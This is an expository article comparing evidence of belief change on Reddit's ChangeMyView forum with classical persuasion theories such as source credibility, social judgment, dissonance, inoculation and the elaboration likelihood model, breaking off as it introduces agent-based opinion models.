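# How Beliefs Change in Online Discussion, Compared with Classical Theories of Persuasion

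## What counts as a change of belief, and how can it be seen in online text?

Persuasion means trying to change someone's belief or attitude through communication, or succeeding in doing so. Psychologists based their main theories of persuasion on laboratory experiments, small groups and in-person conversations. Much argument now happens in writing on public forums, between strangers and in front of an audience. Because the forums keep the text, researchers can study thousands of disagreements reply by reply. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text and can write, converse and label documents. Researchers use them to analyze these discussions, and people now argue with them too.

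A change of mind happens in a person, but forums keep only what people write. Anyone studying such changes online first has to decide what counts as one, and then what evidence of it to look for in the text.

### Belief, attitude, opinion and stance

A belief is something a person holds to be true, for instance that speed limits prevent deaths. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation, such as a dislike of speed limits. One can change without the other, as when a driver comes to accept that limits save lives but still resents them. An opinion is a belief or attitude as the person expresses it. A stance is the side a text appears to take, which a reader or a program has to work out from the words. Other writers define these terms differently. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, reserve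 "judgment" for a conclusion that someone infers from evidence, and use "opinion" for a general rating of a person or fact from negative to positive.

Beliefs and attitudes are private, while opinions and stances are public, and the two need not match. Compliance means going along in public without being convinced. Goglia and colleagues give the example of Solomon Asch's experiments, in which participants repeated a group's plainly wrong answer to gain acceptance. Psychologists call this normative influence. Under informational influence, people follow the majority because they find its reasons or evidence good. In both cases, an observer sees only that someone who disagreed now agrees. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a norm but follow it in public because they wrongly assume that everyone else accepts it. An argument can also convince someone who would rather not admit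 it, so that their belief changes but their public stance does not.

### Bayes' rule as a standard

Belief revision is a change in what someone holds true, or in how confident they are, after new information or argument. (Logicians use the same term for rules for revising a set of sentences when a new one conflicts with it.) For degrees of confidence, the usual standard of how far a belief *should* move is Bayes' rule. In its simplest form it works on odds:

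odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Someone who is 70% confident in a claim puts the odds that it is true at 7 to 3. She then learns something that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The ratio in brackets is one third, so her odds become 7 to 9 and her confidence falls to 7/16, or about 44%.

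If she had started at 95%, the same evidence would have lowered her belief only to about 86%. She would have followed the rule exactly and stayed on the same side of the argument. A researcher who records only which side people are on would count a change in the 70% case but not in the 95% case.

Reasonable people can see the same evidence and change their beliefs without ending up closer together. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) opens with an example. Before Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2018, a Marist poll found that 42% of the public were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later, 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. The split followed party lines, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh.

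Freeborn and colleagues argue that moving away from a message need not be a failure of reason, because the force of a piece of evidence depends on the reader's other beliefs, including beliefs about the source. Suppose a source either is reliable or gets things backwards. A reliable source would deny a certain claim with 75% probability if the claim is false and 25% if it is true, and for a source that gets things backwards these figures are reversed. Two readers both start 70% confident in the claim, then hear the source deny it. By Bayes' rule, the reader who is 90% sure that the source is reliable should drop to 50% confidence, while the reader who is 90% sure that it gets things backwards should rise to about 84%. A theory of persuasion therefore has to account for trust as well as arguments.

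### How ChangeMyView works

Most of the evidence on announced changes of mind comes from ChangeMyView (CMV), a forum on the discussion site Reddit that Kal Turnbull founded in January 2013. It had about 211,000 subscribers when Tan, Niculae and colleagues published *Winning Arguments* (2016), the study that most later work builds on. By March 2023 it had over 3 million users, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

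Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, list the forum's rules at the time. The person who starts a thread, the original poster, states a view in a title that begins with "CMV:" and explains the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters. The poster must personally hold the view, be open to changing it, and be available to start talking within three hours. Anyone who replies directly must challenge some aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Comments must add something to the conversation, and they may not be rude or accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their mind. People who have acknowledged or even hinted that their view has changed "in some way" should award a delta, the Greek letter Δ, to the reply responsible. *I understand your perspective* (2026) describes a forum that still has the same basic arrangement, in which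 anyone with a Reddit account can vote or comment, replies branch into a tree, and the poster can mark the replies that changed their view.

Turnbull told the radio reporter Malone (2017), in *Change My View On Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions*, why two of these rules exist. In the early days, people would call a poster an idiot and start a quarrel, or comment just to agree, which was unproductive. Volunteer moderators enforce the rules, and The Next Web (2019) reported that offenders face a three-day ban, and repeat offenders up to a permanent one. One moderator, Peter Hurley, wrote in comments on a blog post by the economist Caplan (2015) that he and his colleagues removed perhaps two or three posts on an average day from people with no intention of reconsidering anything.

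To give a delta, a user has to explain how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public ranking of who has earned the most. Readers other than the original poster can also give deltas. Tan and colleagues leave those out of their counts, but *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (Priniski and Horne, 2018) includes them, so the meaning of "delta" varies slightly between studies.

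Malone describes one thread from the poster's side. At Christmas 2016, Liz Weeks offended her mother by saying that cash was the most useful present she could get. Wondering whether she was wrong, she posted on CMV that cash should be an acceptable answer when one adult asks another what they want for Christmas. She reasoned that a gift exists to make the recipient happy, and that cash does this best. Many challengers attacked the premise, telling her that her focus on the recipient was inappropriate. She did not change her mind over thirty-five pages of discussion. Then someone accepted the premise but argued that cash does not always do the most for the recipient, because people do not always know the best thing to buy for themselves. Weeks thought this was a very good point, explained why, and gave a delta.

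She gave up the claim that cash always serves the recipient best, but she kept her idea of what gifts are for and may well have gone on thinking that asking for cash is acceptable.

Tan and colleagues illustrate such a discussion with a thread in which the poster argued for legalising the tontine, a pool of money whose yearly payouts are split equally among the members still alive. The thread drew 54 replies, an average number. One challenger started early and debated the poster at length, but neither yielded, though both were polite. Another challenger later posted a single reply in a separate branch, and the poster answered it with a delta. DeltaBot confirmed the delta, and the conversation in that branch continued. Of the 17 replies that Tan and colleagues reproduce, the poster credited only the second challenger's.

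### What a delta leaves out

A poster who awards a delta announces a change of view, and *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) says the poster "admits" to one. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, modifications of a view, and concessions in which someone grants a good point without really changing their mind. Any of these can earn a delta. A delta may also apply to only part of a view. In a thread on small businesses used as an example in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022), the poster gave deltas to three replies for different points, including that "large" and "small" businesses would be hard to define. Counting these deltas as three changes of mind would overstate what happened, and counting the thread as one conversion might too.

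Other changes never receive a delta. Priniski and Horne acknowledge that some users may be unwilling to award one even when an argument has persuaded them. Tan, in a blog post about the 2016 study, remarks that people often shift gradually over years, so that no exact moment or cause can be found. A thread that ends in a day or two cannot show such gradual change, or show whether a view later changes back. One of Caplan's readers wrote that arguments had changed his view on fairly important topics, but that it had then changed back.

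A missing delta can also mean that the poster never read the comment. *The language of opinion change on social media* covers nine years of CMV threads on social and political subjects, with 3,690,687 comments. Posters gave deltas to 38,165 of these comments, about 1%, and replied to another 504,550 without giving one. They never replied to the remaining 85% or so, and the text doesn't show how many of those they read. Of the comments that did get a reply, about 7% received a delta.

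A poster may also give a delta to only one of several replies that changed their mind. Tan and colleagues print two replies to a poster who wanted drivers to choose their own speed. One asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would settle blame after a crash. The other, which received the delta, described slow and fast drivers sharing a road with no idea what to expect of each other. We don't know whether the questions about courts had already weakened the poster's confidence.

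The opposite error is a delta awarded without a change of belief. CMV's rules ask for a delta at even a hint of a shift, and a poster may feel that courtesy requires one after someone has spent an hour replying. Hurley thought outright fakes were uncommon and fairly easy to spot, since people who pretend to hold a view tend to give in completely to the first replies. Polite deltas are harder to detect because they come with a plausible explanation. Requiring an explanation probably screens out the laziest awards, but the poster still writes it in public, to the person who hopes to have persuaded them.

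### Stance labels, networks and surveys

Most platforms have no delta, so researchers look for other signs of change. One method is to label the stance of a person's successive posts, by hand or with a language model, and check whether the label changes. This can detect a gradual shift that the writer never mentions, but labelling errors can look like changes of mind. Suppose a labeller who must choose between "for" and "against" is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Someone who never changes their mind will then get two different labels on two posts 18% of the time. Two labels also can't show that someone has become less confident, and Goglia and colleagues complain that studies too often reduce opinions to such a pair. They avoid the labelling problem by studying a Reddit community whose members state explicit verdicts on everyday dilemmas, and they compare verdicts before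 and after the site reveals the majority's. But they compare the group's verdicts as a whole, which can shift because different people are posting. People who change sides may also stop posting without mentioning the change.

Researchers can also infer a position from the accounts that someone follows or reposts, which lets them include the many users who never argue. This is the least direct evidence of belief. People follow opponents to monitor them and repost things to mock them. They also seek out those who already agree with them (selection, or homophily), so a new cluster of like-minded contacts may reflect an earlier change of belief or no change at all.

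Survey answers before and after a discussion come closest to measuring belief itself. Respondents can answer in private and on a scale, so a survey can record the size of a change, such as a fall from 70% to 44%. But changes in overall shares don't show which people changed their minds. In the Kavanaugh polls, the undecided share fell by 20 points, while Ford gained 13 and Kavanaugh 7. This could equally have happened because the undecided split between the two or because many people switched sides in both directions. Researchers must question the same people twice to find out which happened. Even then, the first questionnaire may prompt people to think about the issue, some respondents will give the answer they suppose the researcher wants, and a survey taken straight after the discussion cannot show whether the change lasts.

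Researchers can discourage insincere answers by paying for accuracy. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions whose organisers assign speakers to a side at random. The debaters came to believe more in the facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect persisted after an hour of debate with the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which suggests that the debaters were not just keeping up appearances. The finding also makes compliance harder to separate from conviction, since people who argue in public for a position they did not choose may come to believe some of it.

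In 2015 another of Caplan's readers proposed combining the methods by surveying a random group of people, having them post their views on CMV, and surveying them again later. Priniski and Horne suggest surveying Reddit users to find out how often they change their views without awarding a delta.

### Who argues on ChangeMyView

*ARGUS* (2026) describes CMV as closely resembling everyday, unstructured argument on social media. That seems fair for how the posts look, but it is much less fair for the people and the conditions. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* describes posters who believe their view is accurate but accept that it may be flawed, and they have asked strangers to find the flaw. Elsewhere people mostly meet disagreement without asking for it, and *‘Walking Into a Fire Hoping You Don’t Catch’* (2021) cites a survey in which about 70% of social media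 users found it stressful and frustrating to discuss politics with people they disagree with.

CMV's rules make it even less like an ordinary social media feed. The forum forbids supporters from replying directly to a poster, whereas someone who states a view on an ordinary feed can usually count on a few allies. Moderators also remove insults. Freeborn and colleagues add that CMV users are self-selected for good-faith debate and fluent English, and that their data under-represent polarising political topics and non-Western issues.

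Priniski and Horne think the worry is exaggerated. They found only about two deltas per 400 comments, about as few as they would expect among people in general. But a thread of 400 comments has only one original poster, so the number of deltas per comment is a poor measure of how easily that person changes their mind. In the busier threads that Tan and colleagues examined, about 30% of posters gave at least one delta. Priniski and Horne also say that minds on CMV, as elsewhere, are harder to change on social and moral issues, but in their own data deltas are about as common on those issues as on lighter ones such as films.

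Hurley pointed out in the forum's favour that the people whose views change are often newcomers, even if the challengers may be regulars. But these newcomers chose to come, and they chose which of their views to expose. People with doubts have more reason to post, so a CMV poster may be closer to 70% confident than 95% before anyone replies. Tan and colleagues present the forum as a place to see whether opinions shift at all under favourable conditions, and they leave open how far their findings apply where people are less open-minded.

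## What do the classical theories of persuasion say, and how were they tested?

Most of the theories that researchers now apply to online argument date from the 1940s to the 1980s. Psychologists and sociologists, most of them American, developed them to explain the effects of films, speeches, advertisements and personal contacts. People often assume that this work describes in-person conversation. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, write that traditional psychological models "focus on face-to-face interactions" and that text-based discussion on social media needs more effective ones. If so, the medium might explain why a theory doesn't fit what happens on a forum. So what participants in the main experiments saw or heard matters, as well as how they responded.

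### The Yale programme

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland studied how orientation films changed the opinions of US soldiers. He then led a research programme at Yale University that broke persuasion into parts, following the political scientist Harold Lasswell's formula of who says what to whom and with what effect. His group varied the source, the message or the audience and kept the rest the same. Much of the work in this tradition assumed that each part matters because it affects how well people take in a message or how readily they then yield to it.

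Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students the same articles under different sources' names. They first surveyed the opinions of students in a Yale history class. Five days later, the senior experimenter came in as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, on antihistamine sales, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The source's name appeared at the end of each article. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for instance, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

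The main analysis covers 61 students and 244 readings of an article. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases where opinions moved towards the article and subtracted those where they moved away. The net figure was 23.0% of cases when the source was trustworthy and 6.6% when it was untrustworthy. The gap varied widely by topic. On submarines, the net figure was 36% for the trustworthy source and zero for the untrustworthy one. On cinemas, the untrustworthy source, a film-gossip columnist, shifted opinions slightly more than the trustworthy one, Fortune magazine.

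The students learned about as much from either kind of source, answering 84.0% of factual questions correctly for the trustworthy sources and 81.5% for the untrustworthy ones. So they had learned what Pravda supposedly wrote but not believed it, which is hard to explain if persuasion is mainly learning the message. Four weeks later, the net change in opinion had fallen to about 12% for the trustworthy sources and risen to 14% for the untrustworthy ones. Hovland had already named such delayed gains the sleeper effect. He and Weiss thought that people remember the content but gradually stop connecting it with the source that made them reject it.

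Later work supports a modest effect of credibility. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 53 datasets with 4,502 participants. Straight after the message, people with a credible source were 0.35 standard deviations closer to its position than people with a non-credible one. At a later test, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations. The first difference means that a random person from the credible-source group would be more persuaded than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if credibility had no effect.

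The sleeper effect is less well established. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish a true delayed increase in persuasion from a "relative" sleeper effect, in which a credible source loses its early advantage. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and colleagues include in their data, the advantage of a credible source had shrunk to almost nothing after three weeks, but it was 0.75 standard deviations among participants whom the experimenters reminded of the source. A forum displays a username beside every comment, so a reader who goes back to an argument is also reminded of its source.

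### Social judgment theory

Hovland's group compared readers' responses to the same article when it was attributed to different sources. But persuasion also depends on how far a message is from what the reader already thinks. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues addressed this in social judgment theory, which they developed in the 1960s. The theory describes a person's attitude as a range of positions rather than a single point. The latitude of acceptance includes the position they like best and others they find tolerable. Further out is the latitude of noncommitment, where they have no strong reaction, and beyond that is the latitude of rejection.

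People perceive a message within or near the latitude of acceptance as closer to their own view than it is (assimilation), and they tend to move towards it. They perceive a message in the latitude of rejection as further away than it is (contrast), and they may stay put or even move away from it (the boomerang effect, or repulsion). Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* that the most effective message should therefore fall near the outer edge of what someone can accept. Someone with a strong personal commitment to an issue usually has a wide latitude of rejection, so they should be hard to persuade unless the message is close to their own view.

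Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko ran the best-known test of how the distance between a message and the reader's own view affects persuasion in 1966. Students, most of whom thought people should sleep eight hours a night, read an essay recommending a specific number of hours, from eight down to zero. The essay carried the name of either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA. As the recommended number fell, students changed their opinions more, up to a point, and then less. The YMCA director had the most influence when he recommended three hours and the physiologist when he recommended one, which suggests that a respected source can recommend a more extreme position before its influence declines.

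Social judgment theory can account for this result, but Bochner and Insko were testing cognitive dissonance theory, which makes a similar prediction. In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) had argued that disagreeing with someone respectable is uncomfortable, and that people can relieve the discomfort by moving towards that person's view or by deciding that the person is not worth listening to. It is easier to dismiss a YMCA director than a Nobel laureate. A reader following Bayes' rule might behave in much the same way, since a recommendation of no sleep at all is good evidence that the source is unreliable. The curve alone can't show which process is at work.

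Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, think that Bayes' rule fits persuasion badly. For example, someone who treats each repetition of an opinion as new evidence will end up certain, whereas we would expect them to settle on the speaker's level of confidence. But this objection applies only to a crude use of the rule, because a sensible Bayesian would not count the same testimony twice.

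Chau and colleagues consider the evidence for the latitudes of acceptance and noncommitment strong. They describe repulsion as perhaps the most controversial part of the theory, because the movement away is usually small and many experiments do not clearly show it. It is also uncertain whether opinion change declines at great distances, since in some experiments it kept rising with distance or levelled off. Defenders can reply that the messages in those experiments were not extreme enough, and Bochner and Insko did have to recommend absurdly little sleep to find a decline. But unless researchers measure the latitudes before they send the message, defenders can use that reply to explain away almost any result.

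### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and that they try to remove the conflict, often by changing a belief. In his theory, a person can change their mind without hearing an argument from anyone else.

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell a woman that the work was enjoyable. They thought she was the next participant, but she was an assistant. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who had told no lie later rated the tasks at −0.45 on average, those paid $20 at −0.05, and those paid $1 at +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, while the students paid $1 had little excuse and so came to believe that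 the tasks had been fairly pleasant.

This experiment included a live conversation, but the participant did the persuading. The result resembles what Schwardmann and colleagues found with debaters and their assigned sides.

Most later experiments had participants write an essay against their own opinion, and varied how free they felt to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that people will change their views more when they feel free, because they can't blame the experimenter. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a test of this prediction, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories and 19 countries (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). Freedom to refuse made no significant difference to how much participants changed their views.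 But those who wrote against their own opinion changed their views more than those who wrote about something neutral (also reported in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science*, 2024).

So arguing for a position seems to draw people towards it, but perhaps not for Festinger's reason. To write the essay, people have to look for good arguments on the other side, and they may find some. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes for.

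### Inoculation

Arguing against a message can also make people harder to persuade. William McGuire compared an untested belief to a body that has never been exposed to a virus. He thought that people who encountered a weak attack on a belief, along with a refutation, would later resist a stronger attack. The weak attack shows them that the belief is vulnerable and gives them practice in counterarguing, which means producing objections to a persuasive message, aloud or in thought.

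McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 with health beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some students worked with essays supporting a belief, and others with essays that raised and refuted objections to it. Two days later they read an attack on the belief. Agreement on a 15-point scale averaged 12.6 when a belief was not attacked and 6.6 when it was attacked and students had no preparation. After an attack, agreement was only slightly higher, at 7.4, among students who had prepared with supporting arguments, but it was 10.3 among those who had worked with refutations.

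Inoculation theory has held up fairly well. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the available experiments and found that inoculated people were about 0.43 standard deviations more resistant to persuasion than people with no preparation, and 0.22 more resistant than people who had seen only supporting arguments. Researchers have since used inoculation against misinformation. However, McGuire chose beliefs that his participants had never had to defend. People who argue about gun control online have usually met the main objections many times, so an essay that raises them again may add little.

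### The elaboration likelihood model

By the late 1970s, researchers had many conflicting findings about persuasion. Expert sources often persuaded people better than inexpert ones, but sometimes expertise made no difference, and occasionally it backfired. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) to reconcile these findings. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. Someone who is able and motivated to do this follows the central route, and their attitude depends on how good they find the arguments. Someone who lacks the ability or motivation follows the peripheral route and relies on a cue such as the speaker's status. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most people usually fall somewhere between them. Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer and predict behaviour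 better.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each sat in a cubicle, out of sight and hearing of the others, and listened over headphones to a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The students believed that they were rating the recording for a campus radio station. The experimenters varied three things:

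- The exam would start either next year, so that it would affect the listeners, or in ten years.
- The proposal came either from a national commission under a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.
- The eight arguments were either strong, with statistics and other data, or weak, with quotations, opinions and anecdotes.

The table gives the average attitude to the exam in each group, in standardised units. Eighteen students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

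| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the listeners, they agreed about 1.1 units more after hearing strong arguments than weak ones, but only about 0.1 more when the source was an expert. When the exam would not affect them, the difference between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, and the difference between the sources grew to 0.7. Remembering the arguments was almost unrelated to agreeing with them, so agreement apparently depended on what people thought about the arguments rather than on whether they had learned them.

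The experiment did not separate the speaker's expertise from the quality of his arguments as cleanly as its design suggests. The students' ratings of how qualified he was depended more on whether his arguments were strong or weak (7.6 against 4.9, out of 11) than on whether he represented the commission or the school (6.8 against 5.7), so they were judging expertise partly from the arguments. Still, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) found the same pattern of persuasion with magazine advertisements in which sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product.

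### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time. In her heuristic-systematic model, people want to know whether a message is right but don't want to put more effort into it than necessary. They may examine the arguments (systematic processing) or apply a rule of thumb (heuristic processing), such as that experts can be trusted, that people usually agree with those they like, or that a view most of the audience rejects is probably wrong. In later versions, people put in just enough effort to feel sufficiently confident, and they can use both kinds of processing at once.

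Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read the transcript of an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for sleeping less or for dividing the academic year into three terms. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a second session, which never took place, and the others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more when they had read six arguments, whether or not the administrator was likeable. Those who expected to discuss a different topic changed their opinions more when he was likeable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference to them.

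However, the difference between these two groups was not statistically reliable, so the experiment did not show that involvement changes what persuades people. The probabilities of getting differences at least as large by chance were 24% and 25%. The contrast was clearer in a second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto. Students with little at stake changed by 4.7 points on a 15-point scale after one argument from a likeable man and by 2.2 after five arguments from an unlikeable one. Students with more at stake changed slightly more after the five arguments. Petty and colleagues also pointed out that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since people can be impressed by a long list without reading it. This was why their exam experiment always used eight.

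Chaiken also telephoned the participants in her first experiment about ten days later, pretending to conduct a campus survey. Opinion change had held steady among those who had expected to discuss the topic. Among students who had not expected to discuss it and had met the likeable man, it had fallen from 2.6 points to 1.7. This gives some support to the claim that thinking about arguments makes opinion change last longer.

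### How well has the elaboration likelihood model held up?

Social judgment theory and the ELM seem to make conflicting predictions when people care a great deal about an issue. Sherif's theory predicts that they are harder to persuade, while Petty and Cacioppo's predicts that they are easier to persuade with strong arguments and harder with weak ones. Johnson and Eagly offered a solution in their 1989 meta-analysis by separating people who care because an issue touches their values from people who care because a decision will affect them. A threat to people's values made them harder to persuade in general. A practical stake made them more responsive to strong arguments, as the ELM predicts, but the evidence about weak arguments was less consistent. The pattern the ELM predicts was clearer in studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates than in other researchers' studies.

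A doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, also describes results on practical stakes as "somewhat unstable". It suggests this is because having a stake in a subject leads people to weigh arguments fairly only when they have few existing ideas about it, and two experiments gave this some support.

In 1993 Mark Hamilton and two colleagues proposed that the peripheral route matters only when people are forming a new attitude, which Petty's group denied. Kumkale and colleagues' results were closer to Hamilton's position. Among people with no existing attitude, a credible source had an advantage of 0.75 standard deviations if they knew little about the subject and 0.46 if they knew a lot. Among people who already had an attitude, the figures were 0.33 and 0.24, a difference that was not statistically significant. A credible source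 still helped a little with these people, but it did not reliably help more when they were less able to think the matter through.

This meta-analysis covers only experiments that measured attitudes at least twice, which excludes the exam experiment, and its coders usually had to infer from the topic whether participants already had an attitude. The meta-analysis still matters for CMV, where every original poster has an attitude and has just defended it in writing.

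In 2016, Charles Ebersole and many colleagues tried to replicate a 1983 experiment in which people who enjoy thinking had distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Their project, Many Labs 3, again found that strong arguments were more persuasive, but it found no larger advantage among people who enjoy thinking. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu replied in 2017 that the materials were unsuited to testing the theory, and they reproduced the original result with revised materials.

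Critics have long complained that this kind of repair is too easy, because the model explains results afterwards better than it predicts them. One of their two main grounds is the definition of a strong argument. Petty and colleagues chose as "strong" the arguments that had mostly produced favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, so it is not very surprising that such arguments persuade people who think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) went back to Petty and Cacioppo's materials to see what distinguishes strong arguments from weak ones.

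The other complaint is that a single feature can affect persuasion in several ways, one of which will fit almost any result. A speaker's expertise can act as a cue for people who aren't thinking much, act as evidence for people who are, bias how they read the arguments, or prompt people to start thinking.

Petty and Cacioppo answer that a feature's role depends on how much people are thinking, which an experimenter can control in advance. Rhetorical questions, for example, made uninvolved listeners think more about a message but distracted involved ones. The model was not meant to explain what makes an argument strong. Petty and Cacioppo use arguments pretested as strong or weak to find out how much people are thinking, since people who aren't thinking won't notice the difference.

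This seems a good defence of the laboratory work. It helps less with a forum, where nobody controls how hard a poster thinks and researchers have to guess from the text. Hoang and colleagues criticise both the ELM and Chaiken's model on this point, calling them mainly descriptive and of limited use for predicting whether an individual message will succeed.

### Personal influence

The psychologists' experiments reveal little about where people normally encounter persuasive messages. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied this in *Personal Influence* (1955). They interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about recent changes of mind on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and asked what had influenced them. They also tried to find and interview the people the women named.

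Personal contacts seemed to matter more than newspapers, magazines or radio. Some women were opinion leaders, who paid more attention than others to the media on a subject and passed on what they learned, often to people of much the same social standing. Katz and Lazarsfeld called this process the two-step flow. Someone who led on fashion did not necessarily lead on politics.

The researchers studied ordinary conversation, but they relied on people's memories of it instead of observing it. A woman might well remember a friend's recommendation and forget the magazine that had made her receptive to it. Later researchers also found that plenty of information reaches people directly from the media and that opinion leaders influence one another. The idea that a few well-informed people pass on much of what others hear has lasted better than the idea that information moves in exactly two steps,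 from the media to opinion leaders and then to everyone else.

### How much of this was face to face?

Very little of this research tested persuasion in conversation. Hovland and Weiss used booklets, Bochner and Insko used essays, as did McGuire, Chaiken used printed transcripts, and Petty and colleagues used a tape and then magazine advertisements. Two people did talk in the peg-turning experiment, but Festinger and Carlsmith measured the change in the one doing the persuading. The closest thing to a debate is in *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, in which participants watched two people talk, much as some people read a thread without posting. Participants with a personal stake attended to the arguments regardless of which speaker was easier to see.

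The common claim is therefore wrong about the experiments, but it is understandable. *Social Judgment Theory*, a page on the website of the textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory*, lists the theory under interpersonal communication. Group experiments such as Asch's did put people in a room together. The theories are also general enough to apply to conversation, even if their authors seldom tested them on it.

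Participants in this research thus commonly read arguments from strangers, but the strangers did not answer their objections. A student in the exam experiment who thought of a flaw in a taped argument got no reply. The classical experiments could therefore measure silent counterarguing, but not what happens when someone answers it. On CMV, the challenger can read the poster's objection and reply to it, drop a weak point or concede part of the case.

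The classical experiments also had a captive audience, and Hovland and Weiss warned that their findings applied only to that situation. Someone browsing a forum can stop at the title, the username or the opening sentence. *On the Internet Nobody Knows You're an Expert* (Ilsley, 2005) found no real difference in attitude change between computer-based and face-to-face discussion, and it describes online reading as a series of stages, with people able to reject a message at any stage. People in a laboratory start partway through, because the experimenter has made the earlier choices for them. A cue such as the author's name could therefore have more influence online, where it can affect which arguments people read.

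Participants in the exam experiment also answered without an audience, whereas a CMV poster answers in front of other readers.

### Predictions to check against online data

Researchers could test the theories' predictions against a large record of online discussion. They would have to allow for other explanations of each result, such as experienced challengers writing better arguments.

- **Source credibility:** Of two equally good replies, the one from the challenger with the better reputation should more often earn a delta. If reputation makes no difference once the quality of the reply is held constant, the Yale finding doesn't carry over.
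- **Distance:** Replies that ask for a moderate change should succeed more often than those that ask for a very small or very large one, and trusted challengers should be able to ask for more. A success rate that only falls as distance grows would count against social judgment theory, unless even the closest replies already lie outside what posters can accept.
- **Repulsion:** After meeting a message far from their own view, people should sometimes move further away from it. This should be uncommon and the movements small.
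- **Arguing for a position:** People who repeatedly argue for a position should become more committed to it, including challengers who took it up only for the sake of debate.
- **Inoculation:** Posters who raise and refute an objection in their opening post should be harder to persuade with that objection than posters who give only reasons in their own favour.
- **Involvement:** When an issue affects posters personally, the quality of the arguments should matter more and the challenger's reputation less. If the findings of Kumkale and colleagues on existing attitudes apply, however, a personal stake should make little difference to the effect of reputation.
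- **Rules of thumb:** Readers with little at stake should be more likely to vote for replies that are long, list many points or already have many votes, whatever their quality.
- **Durability:** Posters who explain a change of view by discussing the arguments should keep to it in later posts more often than those who mainly praise the challenger.
- **Two-step flow:** A fairly small number of well-informed users should bring in much of the outside material that changes minds, and they should be different people on different subjects.

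## How are these theories turned into models of whole populations?

The classical experiments mostly followed one person's response to one message. On a forum, someone who changes their mind goes on to write to other people, who may change theirs in turn, and the overall result is hard to work out in one's head. Researchers therefore use agent-based models, computer programs in which simulated people, called agents, repeatedly exchange opinions and change them by a fixed rule that represents a psychological theory. Running the program shows whether a population that followed the rule would come to agree, split into camps or keep a range of views.

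Most of these models treat an opinion as a number. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) point out that the number can represent a belief (how fast do people drive on this road?), an attitude (how good or bad is it to drive that fast?) or even a behaviour. In the example below, it represents support for lower speed limits, from 0 for completely against to 1 for completely in favour. Ana is at 0.1, Ben at 0.4 and Cara at 0.9.

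### Averaging

The oldest rule goes back to the psychologist John French in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its best-known form in 1974. In every round, each person adopts a weighted average of everyone's current opinion, including their own:

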